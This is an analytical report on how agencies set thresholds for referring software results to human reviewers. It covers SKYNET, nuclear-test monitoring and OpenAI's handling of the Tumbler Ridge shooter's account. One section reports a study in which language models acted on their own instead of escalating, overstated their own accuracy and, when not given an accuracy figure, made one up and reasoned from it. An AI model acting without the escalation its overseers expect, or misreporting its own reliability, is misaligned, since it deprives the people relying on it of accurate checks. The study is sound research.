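Exact probabilities are unnecessary away from the two limits. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that if the upper limit is 0.8, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. An agency should therefore do most of its calibration checks near the limits.

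The agency can also set the limits without converting scores to probabilities. It takes past results that it knows were right or wrong, tries pairs of cutoffs on the raw score, and keeps the pair that would have had the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes one such method, the ROC-based rule, and cites research in which it did better than Chow's rule on real data. The agency still needs enough genuine past cases to see what each cutoff would have missed.

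Some items also take longer to review than others, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of review varies from item to item. If an intercept in a rare dialect takes an hour to review, r is 12. With F at 50 and the same fallible reviewer, the lower limit rises from 0.44 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The agency should then leave unread a dialect intercept that has a 1 per cent chance of being genuine, although it would refer an ordinary intercept with the same chance. If the most dangerous group speaks that dialect, M should be higher for its messages, which would lower the limit again.

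### A million items and 40 analyst-hours

The cost rule treats each result separately, but analysts must review all the flagged results in the same working day. Suppose software processes one million items a day, of which ten are genuine. It detects 90 per cent of the genuine items and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore produces about 1,009 flags, nine of them genuine. Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each takes about 84 analyst-hours.

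Fewer than one flag in a hundred is right, although the software classifies 99.9 per cent of items correctly. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99.999 per cent correctly but miss all ten genuine items.

Suppose also that this agency never acts on a flag without review, so only the lower limit matters. The average flag has a 0.9 per cent chance of being genuine, above the lower limit of 0.44 per cent. If every flag's chance is above that limit, the agency should review all 1,009 under the cost rule.

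Now suppose the agency has only 40 hours of analysts' time a day, enough for 480 flags. If the analysts pick flags at random, they will see about four of the nine genuine ones. If they keep the other 529 for later, the backlog after a week will be about 3,700 flags, nearly eight days' work. They could instead look at every flag for 2.4 minutes, but they might overlook more of the genuine ones.

Starting with the highest-scoring flags works better. If the scores are informative, the top 480 might contain six genuine items and the other 529 only three. By reviewing only the top 480, the agency in effect raises its threshold, perhaps to 0.6 per cent. It should make this change openly, because otherwise its managers may believe analysts still review everything above 0.44 per cent.

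The same figures can show whether the agency needs more analysts. The three genuine items that nobody reviews add 3,000 units of error cost. Reviewing the remaining flags would instead add 529 units for analysts' time and about 1,915 for reviewers' mistakes, or about 2,444 in total. An agency that believes its own value for M should therefore find the other 44 hours, because refusing would treat a miss as less serious than that value implies.

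### How RAND values errors in intelligence work

The cost of an error is harder to estimate in intelligence than in business. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND report for the US Defense Department, contrasts intelligence with advertising, where a company knows both the cost of an advertisement and the profit from a sale. It finds that when software tells analysts what to read, a false positive also has a fairly clear cost, because it wastes an analyst's time. But there is no obvious way to measure the cost of a report the software misses, because that would require knowing how the report would have changed the analyst's assessment, and how the assessment would have changed a policymaker's decision.

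They also doubt that the harms from the two kinds of error can be added together. A false missile warning disrupts a military base for some hours, while failing to warn of a real attack may lead to deaths, and these harms are not in the same units.

They calculate how many useful items analysts would find for each amount of review time, without assigning a value to misses. In their invented example, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of which are useful, and has time to review 100. Without help, she finds one useful image every ten days. The first of two systems identifies 62 per cent of the useful images and correctly rejects 98 per cent of the others, and with its help she finds three a day. The second identifies only 10 per cent but correctly rejects 99 per cent, and she finds one a day. The second system has the higher overall accuracy, so an agency that chose software by that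 measure would buy the worse one.

The report concludes that, under most conditions, software should flag exactly as many items as analysts can review. If it flags more, analysts choose at random from a pool with a smaller share of useful items. If it flags fewer, they spend the rest of their time on unflagged items, with no help in choosing among them. This assumes that the software only marks items as useful or not useful. Analysts who can see the software's scores can start with the highest-scored items and stop when their time runs out.

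Ish and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness is a matter of degree, and that their model is poorly suited to warning systems, whose alerts often arrive one at a time. An analyst can't rank an alert against one that hasn't arrived yet. For such a system the agency needs a fixed threshold, which it can set from the number of alerts on past days, leaving analysts some spare time for busy days.

The method still requires a judgement about how much a miss matters, because someone has to decide how many hours to provide. The report describes a decision-maker who chooses to review 20 per cent of items, which gives about a 90 per cent chance of catching any given useful item, because near certainty would take twice the effort. With 10,000 images, ten of them useful, the decision-maker would be declining 2,000 more reviews that would find about one more useful image, and so judging that missing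 that image matters less than the time those reviews would take.

### SKYNET and the couriers in 55 million phone records

SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program, shows how much the base rate matters. The Intercept (2015), which published slides about the program leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA used it to search Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like al-Qaeda's couriers. It looked for signs such as frequent SIM card swaps, phones that only received calls, and overnight trips. In one experiment, described in June 2012, analysts gave it 55 million phone records.

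Estimates of how many people SKYNET wrongly flagged range from a few thousand to about 99,000, partly because the NSA's slides contain more than one error rate. Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) estimates that it would wrongly identify about 15,000 people, by applying a false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent to Pakistan's whole population, then approaching 200 million. The same rate gives 4,400 for the 55 million phone users whose records the NSA had. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also cites a rate of 0.18 per cent from some of the NSA's tests, which would mean about 99,000 of those users.

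The program's false alarm rates were very low "if we're allowed to miss half" of the couriers, according to a slide quoted in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* Nobody has published the number of couriers in the records. If there were 100, the program would have found 50 of them and flagged 4,400 innocent people, so about 1 per cent of the people it flagged would have been couriers. At the higher error rate, the share would have been about one in 2,000.

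Both error rates are also uncertain. According to Popular Science, the NSA tested the program with only seven known terrorists and a random sample of 100,000 phone users. It trained the program on six of the seven and tested whether it could find the seventh. If the program found three or four of them over repeated tests, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. If the rate of 0.008 per cent came from the sample of phone users, it represents eight people. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the program on the same records it used for training. Holding back one terrorist at a time partly answers this objection, but the NSA may still have trained and tested the program on the same ordinary phone users.

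The program's highest-scoring match for travel between Peshawar and Lahore was apparently Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A journalist who interviews al-Qaeda's leaders may travel and telephone much as a courier does, so an analyst would need to know his job to interpret the match. The NSA knew where Zaidan worked, since its slide named his employer, but it still described him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He already had a watch-list number, so the program was probably not the original reason for the suspicion. In its slides, the NSA also treated it as encouraging that 21 of the top 500 matches were already under surveillance. That suggests that the program found people who interested the NSA, but not that they were couriers.

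The cost of a false positive, F, depends on what the NSA did with the results, which is also unclear. If a match only led an analyst to look at someone's file, F might be small, although 4,400 checks taking a day each would still occupy 20 analysts for 220 working days. If a match contributed to a drone strike, F would be enormous. An agency that uses one list of matches for both purposes needs a different threshold for each.

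### Language models that decide when to escalate

A language model working on its own sets a threshold whenever it decides whether to continue or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured these thresholds in eight models, using decisions that people had already made in five domains: hotel bookings, loan applications, the moderation of Wikipedia comments, film recommendations, and ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each model predicted what the person had decided, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human.

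If an error is R times as bad as an escalation, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R, which is 75 per cent when R = 4. To find each model's actual threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, leaving out the ethical dilemmas, which the models nearly always escalated.

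Turning the formula round gives the value of R that each threshold implies.

| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No value fits |

Nobody had told the models how serious to consider an error. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same developer, yet GPT-5-nano behaved as if errors were about five times as serious as GPT-5-mini did. An agency that replaced one with the other could therefore change its referral policy unintentionally.

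The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate from how often it escalated when it was not given the accuracy figure, which assumes that its threshold stays the same. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66 per cent of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 on some Wikipedia comments, although its average estimate of 80 per cent was close to its average accuracy of 78 per cent. If a model has a threshold of 75 per cent but overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, it escalates only when its actual accuracy is below 65 per cent.

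Some interventions helped. The researchers measured how often two models chose the lower-cost option when an error cost four times as much as an escalation.

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Telling the model the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before the answer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got the best results by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that used the accuracy figure to calculate the expected cost of an error, then compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training. When they withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and calculated correctly from the wrong number. Its score fell to about 84 per cent overall, and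 to between 48 and 68 per cent when an error cost four times as much as an escalation.

The trained model had therefore learned to apply the rule but not to judge its own reliability. An intelligence agency rarely has a trustworthy accuracy figure for the case at hand that it could give a model. When it does, ordinary software can do the calculation, which would keep the threshold where officials can read and change it.

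The experiment also assigned the same cost to both kinds of error. With a single threshold of 75 per cent, a model that was 90 per cent sure an intercept was harmless would file it. Under the agency's costs above, with M at 1,000 and F at 50, the remaining 10 per cent chance of a threat is more than 20 times the lower limit for referral. An agency that lets a model escalate should give it separate costs for misses and false alarms, and test it on cases where the unlikely reading is the dangerous one.

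### Learning to defer

The formulas above use one pair of error rates for all reviews, but a reviewer may be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. A method called learning to defer trains the referral rule on reviewers' own errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trace it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. The system learns from past cases that include the software's answer, the reviewer's answer and the truth. It then refers the cases in which the reviewer is likely to do better than the software, which aren't always those in which the software's confidence is lowest.

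Suppose software makes 100 errors on 1,000 clear photographs and 100 on 1,000 radar images, while a reviewer would make 20 on the same photographs and 150 on the same radar images.

| What the agency refers | Total errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 |
| Everything | 170 |
| Only the radar images | 250 |
| Only the photographs | 120 |

A manager could not find the best policy by setting a threshold on the software's confidence, because the software is equally reliable on both kinds of image. The manager might even choose the worst policy, reasoning that radar images are hard to read and therefore need an expert.

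An agency can get part of the benefit by estimating m and f separately for each kind of result and putting them into the formulas. With M at 1,000, F at 50 and f at 5 per cent, the review band is about 0.004–0.69 for a reviewer who misses 2 per cent of genuine items and 0.009–0.07 for one who misses 60 per cent.

The method needs more data than many intelligence tasks can provide. In the million-item example there are only ten genuine items a day, and the agency may never learn the truth about some of them. If the training data contain only cases the software referred, the agency also can't use them to learn how reviewers would have handled the rest. The rule also becomes outdated when reviewers change. If a radar specialist joins the team, a system trained on her predecessors' mistakes won't send her radar images, so it won't collect the data needed to correct it.

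### When nobody can price a missed attack

An agency doesn't always need the right value of M to set a useful threshold. It can calculate how far the threshold moves under different values, and whether the change affects what it would do. This helps answer the objection that the threshold is only a guess because no calculation can tell officials what value to put on a missed attack.

The intercept about the driver has a 10 per cent chance of concerning a murder. With F at 50 and the same fallible reviewer as before, filing it unread is the best choice only if the harm from missing the murder is less than about 41 units, equivalent to three and a half hours of an analyst's time. Even officials who disagree about the value of a life by a factor of a thousand will all put the harm above that. If they put it above about 2,100 units, the best choice under the formula is to warn the police at once,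 because the analyst might wrongly reject the intercept. The agency could do that and have the analyst review the intercept afterwards.

The choice of M can matter more when the stream of results is large. This table uses the earlier example of a day with a million items, with invented figures for how the probabilities are spread.

| Cost of a miss | Lower limit | Items referred a day | Genuine items among them | Analyst-hours |
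|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2% | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.44% | 1,009 | 9 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 0.044% | 2,000 | 9.8 | 167 |

Officials who can't agree whether to value a miss at 1,000 units or 10,000 can compare the last two rows instead. The higher value would take another 83 hours of analysts' time a day and give them about four more genuine items every five days. The choice is still hard, but officials are used to weighing staff against results. If the higher value added only ten items a day for review, they could adopt it without settling the disagreement.

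They should test F in the same way, because the people who set it seldom bear the cost of a false positive. For the same intercept, with M back at 1,000, filing costs less than review once acting on a false report costs more than about 1,760 units, or 146 hours of analysts' time. A mistaken warning to the police costs far less than that, but a mistaken arrest may cost more. The agency should therefore set a separate F for each response it might make to the intercept.

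## Writing escalation criteria: what triggers them, who decides and how soon

A threshold helps an agency decide which results a person should review. An analyst on duty overnight also has to know whom to call, how long to wait for an answer, and what to do if nobody picks up. The agency should write these instructions in advance, because people who have to improvise under pressure may just wait.

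### Combining the threshold with mandatory referrals

The agency now has a list of mandatory referrals and a review band for other results. It can apply them in this order.

1. If the result is on the list of mandatory referrals, refer it, whatever its score.
2. If it meets one of the agency's other triggers, such as a possible threat to life, refer it to the person named for that trigger.
3. Otherwise, refer it if its probability is within the review band.

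The agency has to test each condition for referral separately, because a single combined score can miss a mandatory referral. Suppose the score weights the software's uncertainty at 70 per cent and whether referral is mandatory at 30 per cent, and the agency refers anything above 0.5. A face match with a confidence of 0.99 that must be referred then scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.31, so nobody reviews it, even where the law requires two people to do so.

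*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for companies. It defines risk as I(1 − C), where I is the severity of the possible harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is the confidence in the result. In the version Sarker tested, software may act alone only if confidence is at least 0.75, risk is at most 0.10 and severity is at most 0.75. The supporting sources must also have enough authority, apply in the right jurisdiction and agree with one another.

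The separate limit on severity matters because a result with a severity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 has a risk of only 0.09, so the risk limit alone would let it through.

Sarker compared this combined rule with one that used only the model's own confidence, in 200 simulations of 10,000 invented decisions each. Both rules let the software handle about 44 per cent of decisions. Among those, the combined rule reduced the error rate from 12.3 to 8.8 per cent, and serious errors from about 12 to 2.5 per 1,000 decisions. But the simulation set the chance of an error at exactly 1 − C, and the combined rule used C, while the confidence-only rule used just one of its components. No agency has such an exact figure, and Sarker did not model the reviewers' mistakes. The simulation shows that the rule works as designed, but not how much it would help a real agency.

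Mandatory referrals also take up time that the agency counted as available for flags when it set the threshold. In the earlier example, analysts had 40 hours a day, enough to review 480 flags at five minutes each. If 60 mandatory referrals a day take 20 minutes each, they use 20 of those hours and leave time for only 240 flags. The agency then has to raise its threshold again or find more analysts. It should subtract the time for mandatory referrals before it calculates the threshold.

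### An illustrative table of triggers

This table is an illustration, not any agency's actual rule. An agency would choose its own reviewers and times.

| Trigger | Example | Reviewer | Deadline | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible imminent harm | An intercept that could mean a killing on Thursday | A duty officer who can warn the police, with a linguist | Accept the case within 30 minutes; decide while a warning can still help | Call the deputy, then send a warning marked "not reviewed" |
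| Irreversible action | A match that would lead to an air strike | Two analysts working separately, then the official who would order the strike | Before the action | No action |
| A named person affected | A proposal to add someone to a watch list | An analyst trained in identity checks | One working day | The name stays off the list and the case stays open |
| Conflicting sources | Images that suggest a deployment, and an attaché's report of an exercise | The analyst responsible for that country | Four hours | The report goes out with both explanations and states low confidence |
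| Signs of deception | Vehicles that appear in neat rows just before a satellite passes | A specialist in deception who has not worked on the case | One working day | Nobody may use the result as the only support for a conclusion |
| A situation without precedent | A message unlike anything in the software's tests | A senior analyst and someone who tested the software | One working day | The agency withholds the software's interpretation and passes on the original material |

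The reviewer in each row has authority or knowledge that the first analyst may lack. The reviewer for the intercept has the authority to warn the police, and the reviewer for suspected deception knows how the adversary has staged things before. The most senior person on duty may have neither, and would soon have a backlog if every difficult case went to them, although that rule would be simpler.

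Before adopting the table, an agency has to estimate how often each trigger will occur. If each of the six triggers applied to 2 per cent of results, independently of the others, about 11 per cent of results would meet at least one. On a day with a million items, analysts would receive about 114,000 referrals. If they had a total of 40 hours for reviews that day and each review took five minutes, each trigger could occur only about 80 times, or in fewer than one item in 10,000. "Any message that mentions a weapon" is therefore far too broad, but "a message that mentions a weapon, a named person and a date within a week" might be workable.

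Some results will meet two triggers with opposite defaults. The intercept about the driver may concern a killing, so the default is to send a warning. It also implicates the man under surveillance, and the default for him is to keep his name off any list. The agency can do both by telling the police that the driver may be in danger and letting an analyst decide whether to put the other man on a watch list. If two defaults can't be combined, the agency should decide in advance which one takes priority, and apply the shorter of the two deadlines.

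Analysts also need a way to escalate a result that meets none of the triggers. An analyst who has read a group's messages for years may notice that a man has stopped joking with his brother, which nobody would have listed as a trigger.

### Working out the deadline and the default

An agency can set a deadline by working backwards from the harm. Suppose it records the intercept about the driver at noon on Tuesday. Thursday begins 36 hours later, and the police need 12 hours to find the driver and protect him, so the warning must reach them by noon on Wednesday. If a second reviewer needs two hours, the first must finish by 10 a.m. that day.

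A deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. Suppose the agency gives analysts 24 hours from when a message reaches them, and translation takes until 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The deadline is then 6 p.m. on Wednesday, and an analyst could meet it and still warn the police six hours too late. The agency should count from the time of recording, so that the limit includes any wait for software or a linguist.

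A separate, shorter deadline for accepting the case also helps. If the duty officer hasn't acknowledged the intercept within 30 minutes, the system can call the deputy while most of the time before the main deadline remains. Without the shorter deadline, the agency may not discover until 10 a.m. on Wednesday that the officer was ill.

Often nobody knows when the harm might happen. Suppose software picks out people who may be planning an attack, and a committee considers them once a month, so each person waits 15 days on average. If an attacker is equally likely to strike on any of the next 60 days, a quarter of the attacks will come before the committee meets. A daily check with an average wait of half a day would reduce this to less than 1 per cent. The daily check only has to identify the people who can't wait for the meeting.

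The agency can set the default for when no reviewer is available using the same values as for the threshold, where M is how bad a miss is and F is how bad it is to act on a false positive. Acting is better than dismissing when the probability that the result is genuine is more than F/(M + F). With M at 1,000 and F at 50, that is about 5 per cent. The intercept has a 10 per cent chance of concerning a murder, so if nobody answers, the agency should warn the police. If the response were an arrest, with F at 5,000, the limit would be 83 per cent, so the default would be not to arrest.

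This is also a reason to prepare a mild response for each trigger. A patrol car outside the driver's flat does little harm if the fear proves unfounded, so an agency can send one on weak evidence. An agency with no option short of arrest will usually be unable to act.

An unanswered case should also stay open. If the system closes referrals after a week to keep the queue short, the most cases will go unexamined when analysts are busiest, and the agency's queue statistics won't show the backlog.

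### From automatic lists to a reviewed bulletin in nuclear-test monitoring

Intelligence agencies publish little about how results pass from software to analysts, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors for nuclear tests, has published a good deal. Its four kinds of sensor detect vibrations in the ground, sound under water, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 were operating in February 2026, according to CTBTO (2026).

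Software at the organisation's data centre looks for signals that seem to come from one event and estimates where and when it happened. It issues three automatic lists of events. The first appears within about an hour and a half, the second after four hours and the third after six. Later lists can use data that arrived late, so the centre gets early results without treating them as final.

Analysts then work on the third list. Graham and Le Bras describe four stages in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*. Analysts first correct the automatic events, for example by changing a signal's arrival time. They then look for events that the software missed, which is called scanning. Other analysts review the events for quality and completeness, and a last check covers the consistency of the whole bulletin.

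An event needs signals from at least three seismic stations, two underwater-sound stations or two low-pitched-sound stations to enter the late event bulletin, the analysts' own list. The final reviewed bulletin is stricter. It requires three stations from the primary network and a combined weight above 4.6, a score that adds up the measurements supporting the event. Ali and Alamneh counted 1,019,870 events in the late event bulletin and 815,005 in the reviewed bulletin for 2000 to 2024. About one in five events that analysts saved therefore did not qualify for the final bulletin.

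About 20 per cent of the events in the late event bulletin are missing from the third automatic list, and analysts add them by hand. A reviewer who only approved or rejected automatic results would miss these events, which analysts find by looking at the recordings themselves.

Analysts also have to remove events that never happened. Ali and Alamneh describe false associations, in which the software joins signals that don't belong together. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and Rambolamanana (2025) found that analysts re-timed 115,695 signals and re-estimated other measurements for 79,835. Some automatic events failed after these corrections because their signals were invalid or came from fewer than three seismic stations. Making the corrections could delay the bulletin, so Alamneh and colleagues want better automatic processing.

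According to *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, another reason for the false events is that standard software relies almost entirely on stations that detected something and ignores those that didn't. If three distant stations report a signal while ten nearer ones were working and recorded nothing, the event probably didn't happen. An intelligence agency can apply the same test to a report of a large troop movement that no nearby source has mentioned.

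Software then screens the reviewed events for ones that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham give the shares the centre expects.

| Screening result | Expected share of events |
|---|---|
| Not considered, because the magnitude is below 3.5 | 35% |
| Screened out as natural or non-nuclear | 32% |
| Insufficient data | 19% |
| Not screened out | 14% |

"Not screened out" means only that the screening could not rule out a nuclear test, not that anyone suspects one. The category for insufficient data is worth copying, because analysts who can mark a result only as a threat or as harmless will probably mark most doubtful results as harmless, and a later reader will mistake those labels for findings.

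### The disputed event near Lop Nur

Careful review can leave questions unresolved, as a small seismic event from 2020 shows. On 17 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a station had detected a magnitude 2.75 event on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. ThePrint's *‘Not consistent with earthquake’* (2026) reports that the US presented it as a nuclear explosive test. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) records that China called the claim baseless and accused the US of fabricating a pretext to resume its own tests.

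The test-ban organisation (CTBTO) answered on the same day. Its sensors had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 a.m. universal time. Its network can currently identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the CTBTO said both events were far below that level. It said it could not confidently assess their cause "with this data alone".

The organisation's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart. Locations for such weak signals may be imprecise, so the distance doesn't prove that the events had separate causes. But describing the signals as a single explosion is already an interpretation.

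A magnitude of 2.75 is also well below 3.5, where routine screening starts. That limit is sensible for a centre that handles tens of thousands of events a year, but a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Routine screening may therefore leave out the events most likely to be concealed tests. An intelligence agency with a similar cut-off could add a trigger for small events at listed test sites, since such events will be few.

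An independent CSIS study, *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, found nothing conclusive for or against the US claim. CSIS researchers also searched several geological databases and found no seismic event at the site that day. The nearest candidate, which they thought unlikely to be related, was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away at 6:38 p.m. local time, at least 80 minutes after the two small events.

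The search returned nothing, even though the test-ban organisation had recorded something. Public databases can leave out events this small, so an analyst who finds nothing in a database should first check whether it would have included the event.

The Lop Nur event would meet several of the triggers in the table above. The sources conflict, and both governments have a reason to favour their own account. If the US used the event to justify a nuclear test of its own, that decision would also be irreversible. The default should be to report both explanations, state that the seismic data can't show which is right, and name the evidence that might. An analyst facing a deadline may still have to answer that they can't tell.

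The treaty's procedures for investigating smaller explosions and disputed claims would be an obvious next step, but they can't be used until the treaty is in force, and it still needs nine ratifications. An agency should check that every reviewer in its own table is able to act. A specialist in deception who lacks clearance to read the file can't review it, however skilled they are.

### The account that OpenAI banned without telling the police

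Some results call for a decision about whether to tell another organisation. In the best-documented recent case, automated systems at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged an account in June 2025 for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities". The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described, over several days, violent situations involving guns, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*.

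About a dozen employees then examined the messages. Some thought the messages pointed to a possible real threat and that the Canadian authorities should know. Others doubted that the case met the standards for involving the police. The company banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and six people at a school, before killing herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account.

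OpenAI's escalation criterion in 2025 was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met this criterion.

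This criterion required reviewers to judge a threat's credibility from conversations alone, but credibility also depends on whether the person has weapons and has alarmed anyone before. The police had visited her home several times over her mental health and had once removed guns from it, according to Financial Express. They knew this history but didn't have the messages that OpenAI's reviewers had. When reviewers disagree because they lack a fact, an agency should escalate to whoever has it rather than to more colleagues with the same messages.

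The ban enforced OpenAI's rules, but it also meant the company could no longer see what the user did on that account. She continued on another account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning users did not detect. Intelligence services face a similar choice when they can either block a suspect's communications or keep listening. If they block them, they should name someone to watch for the suspect's return.

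Knowing about the attack makes it easy to overstate what OpenAI should have known in June 2025. The reviewers had many other flagged accounts, and no public figure shows how many of those looked just as alarming and came to nothing. Nobody has established that a report would have prevented the attack. The police already knew of the user, and eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. The case is stronger evidence that the criterion was badly suited to its purpose than that a different one would have saved lives.

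### Loosening the criterion

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February 2026, set out what OpenAI had changed. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. The company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT even when violence may be imminent. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under the new protocol. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

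OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

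The main phrase is therefore nearly the same as in 2025, but evidence can now satisfy it even if the user hasn't spelled out the plan. The description includes no deadlines and nothing about what happens if a case waits too long for the deeper investigation.

An invented example shows why requiring all three details (target, means and timing) misses so many real threats. Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts, ten of which belong to people planning an attack. Each of those ten people has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning each detail. Each of the other users, who may be writing thrillers or discussing the news, has a 5 per cent chance.

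| Details required for referral | Planned attacks referred | Harmless accounts referred |
|---|---|---|
| All three | About 1 of 10 | About 1 |
| Any two | 5 of 10 | About 72 |
| Any one | About 9 of 10 | About 1,425 |

Requiring two details instead of three finds about four more of the ten attackers and refers about 70 more harmless people to the police. Requiring only one finds about another four, but adds more than 1,300 harmless people. The example assumes that the details occur independently, but someone who mentions a target may be more likely to mention a date. The company also has to consider the harm to people whom the police visit for no reason. Still, requiring three details can miss nearly all the attackers, even though it seems careful.

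OpenAI may have loosened its criterion before the attack. O'Leary wrote in the letter that the company had begun refining it with outside experts "several months" earlier, but he didn't say when it changed. If the new criterion was already in use by January, applying it to recently banned accounts might have brought the June account back to a reviewer. An agency that loosens a criterion should apply it to the cases that narrowly failed the old one, starting with the most recent.

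### Who decides, and what the recipient can handle

People still dispute who at OpenAI decided not to alert the police, and no court has yet settled the question. In 30 complaints filed on 2 September 2026, people who were at the school allege that the company's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. They also allege that the chief executive, Sam Altman, approved the decision. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claim about the head of that team "absolutely false" and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. Altman has apologised for the failure to alert the police.

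Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, later told a British public inquiry that experts in its legal team make these judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and its account gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge attack, so the legal team's role needs confirming.

In a newspaper column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (2026), the Korean lawyer Jung Ho-seon argues that an organisation should decide in advance who makes such decisions and how to assess how specific and imminent a threat is. It should also keep a record of the reasons and approvals that nobody can alter later. An agency can add a rule for disagreements. If a manager rejects an investigator's recommendation to warn someone, the manager should write down why, and the investigator should be able to take the case to a second named official.

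Jung also points out that OpenAI set its own threshold, so the company could still have had a legal duty to report a case that fell below it. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI has argued in court that it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists, who may have to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats. Jung sees a paradox in that a company that looks for dangerous users may take on more responsibility than one that never looks, and may face claims that it invaded their privacy if it reports them. An intelligence agency usually has clearer legal duties, but its lawyers should confirm them before it writes a criterion, because a court may not accept the criterion as a defence.

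The people who receive referrals also have limited time. At the Southport Inquiry, which is examining a 2024 knife attack on a children's dance class in England, YouTube's head of UK public policy said that the police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes. LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that the inquiry's barrister pressed him on whether the police would not want the information. His objection is sound against a rule that would refer every removed comment, but much weaker against one limited to possible threats to life.

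OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. The number could reflect a looser criterion, more violent users or better detection. To judge the criterion, outsiders would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found useful. The company plans to start publishing reports in early 2027.

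A referral protects people only if someone acts on it. The Southport attacker had been referred three times to Prevent, Britain's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, and the inquiry's first phase found that he "could and should have been" stopped. An agency that refers the same person again should attach the earlier referrals, because several modest concerns about one person can add up to a serious one. It should also agree with the police on a reply date and a named senior officer to call if the reply is late.

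## Making the human review a real check

A human review is a check only if the reviewer can discover that the software is wrong and can then stop the result. If the reviewer approves whatever arrives, the review takes time and corrects none of the software's errors, even when the escalation rule sends each result to the right person in time.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an analyst needs six minutes to confirm a face match by comparing the photographs, dates of birth and travel records. If she has only one minute per match, she can compare the photographs, but she will approve every lookalike who could be ruled out only by date of birth. More time wouldn't help if the file contained only a score. A complete file wouldn't help much either if the travel records were in a language she can't read.

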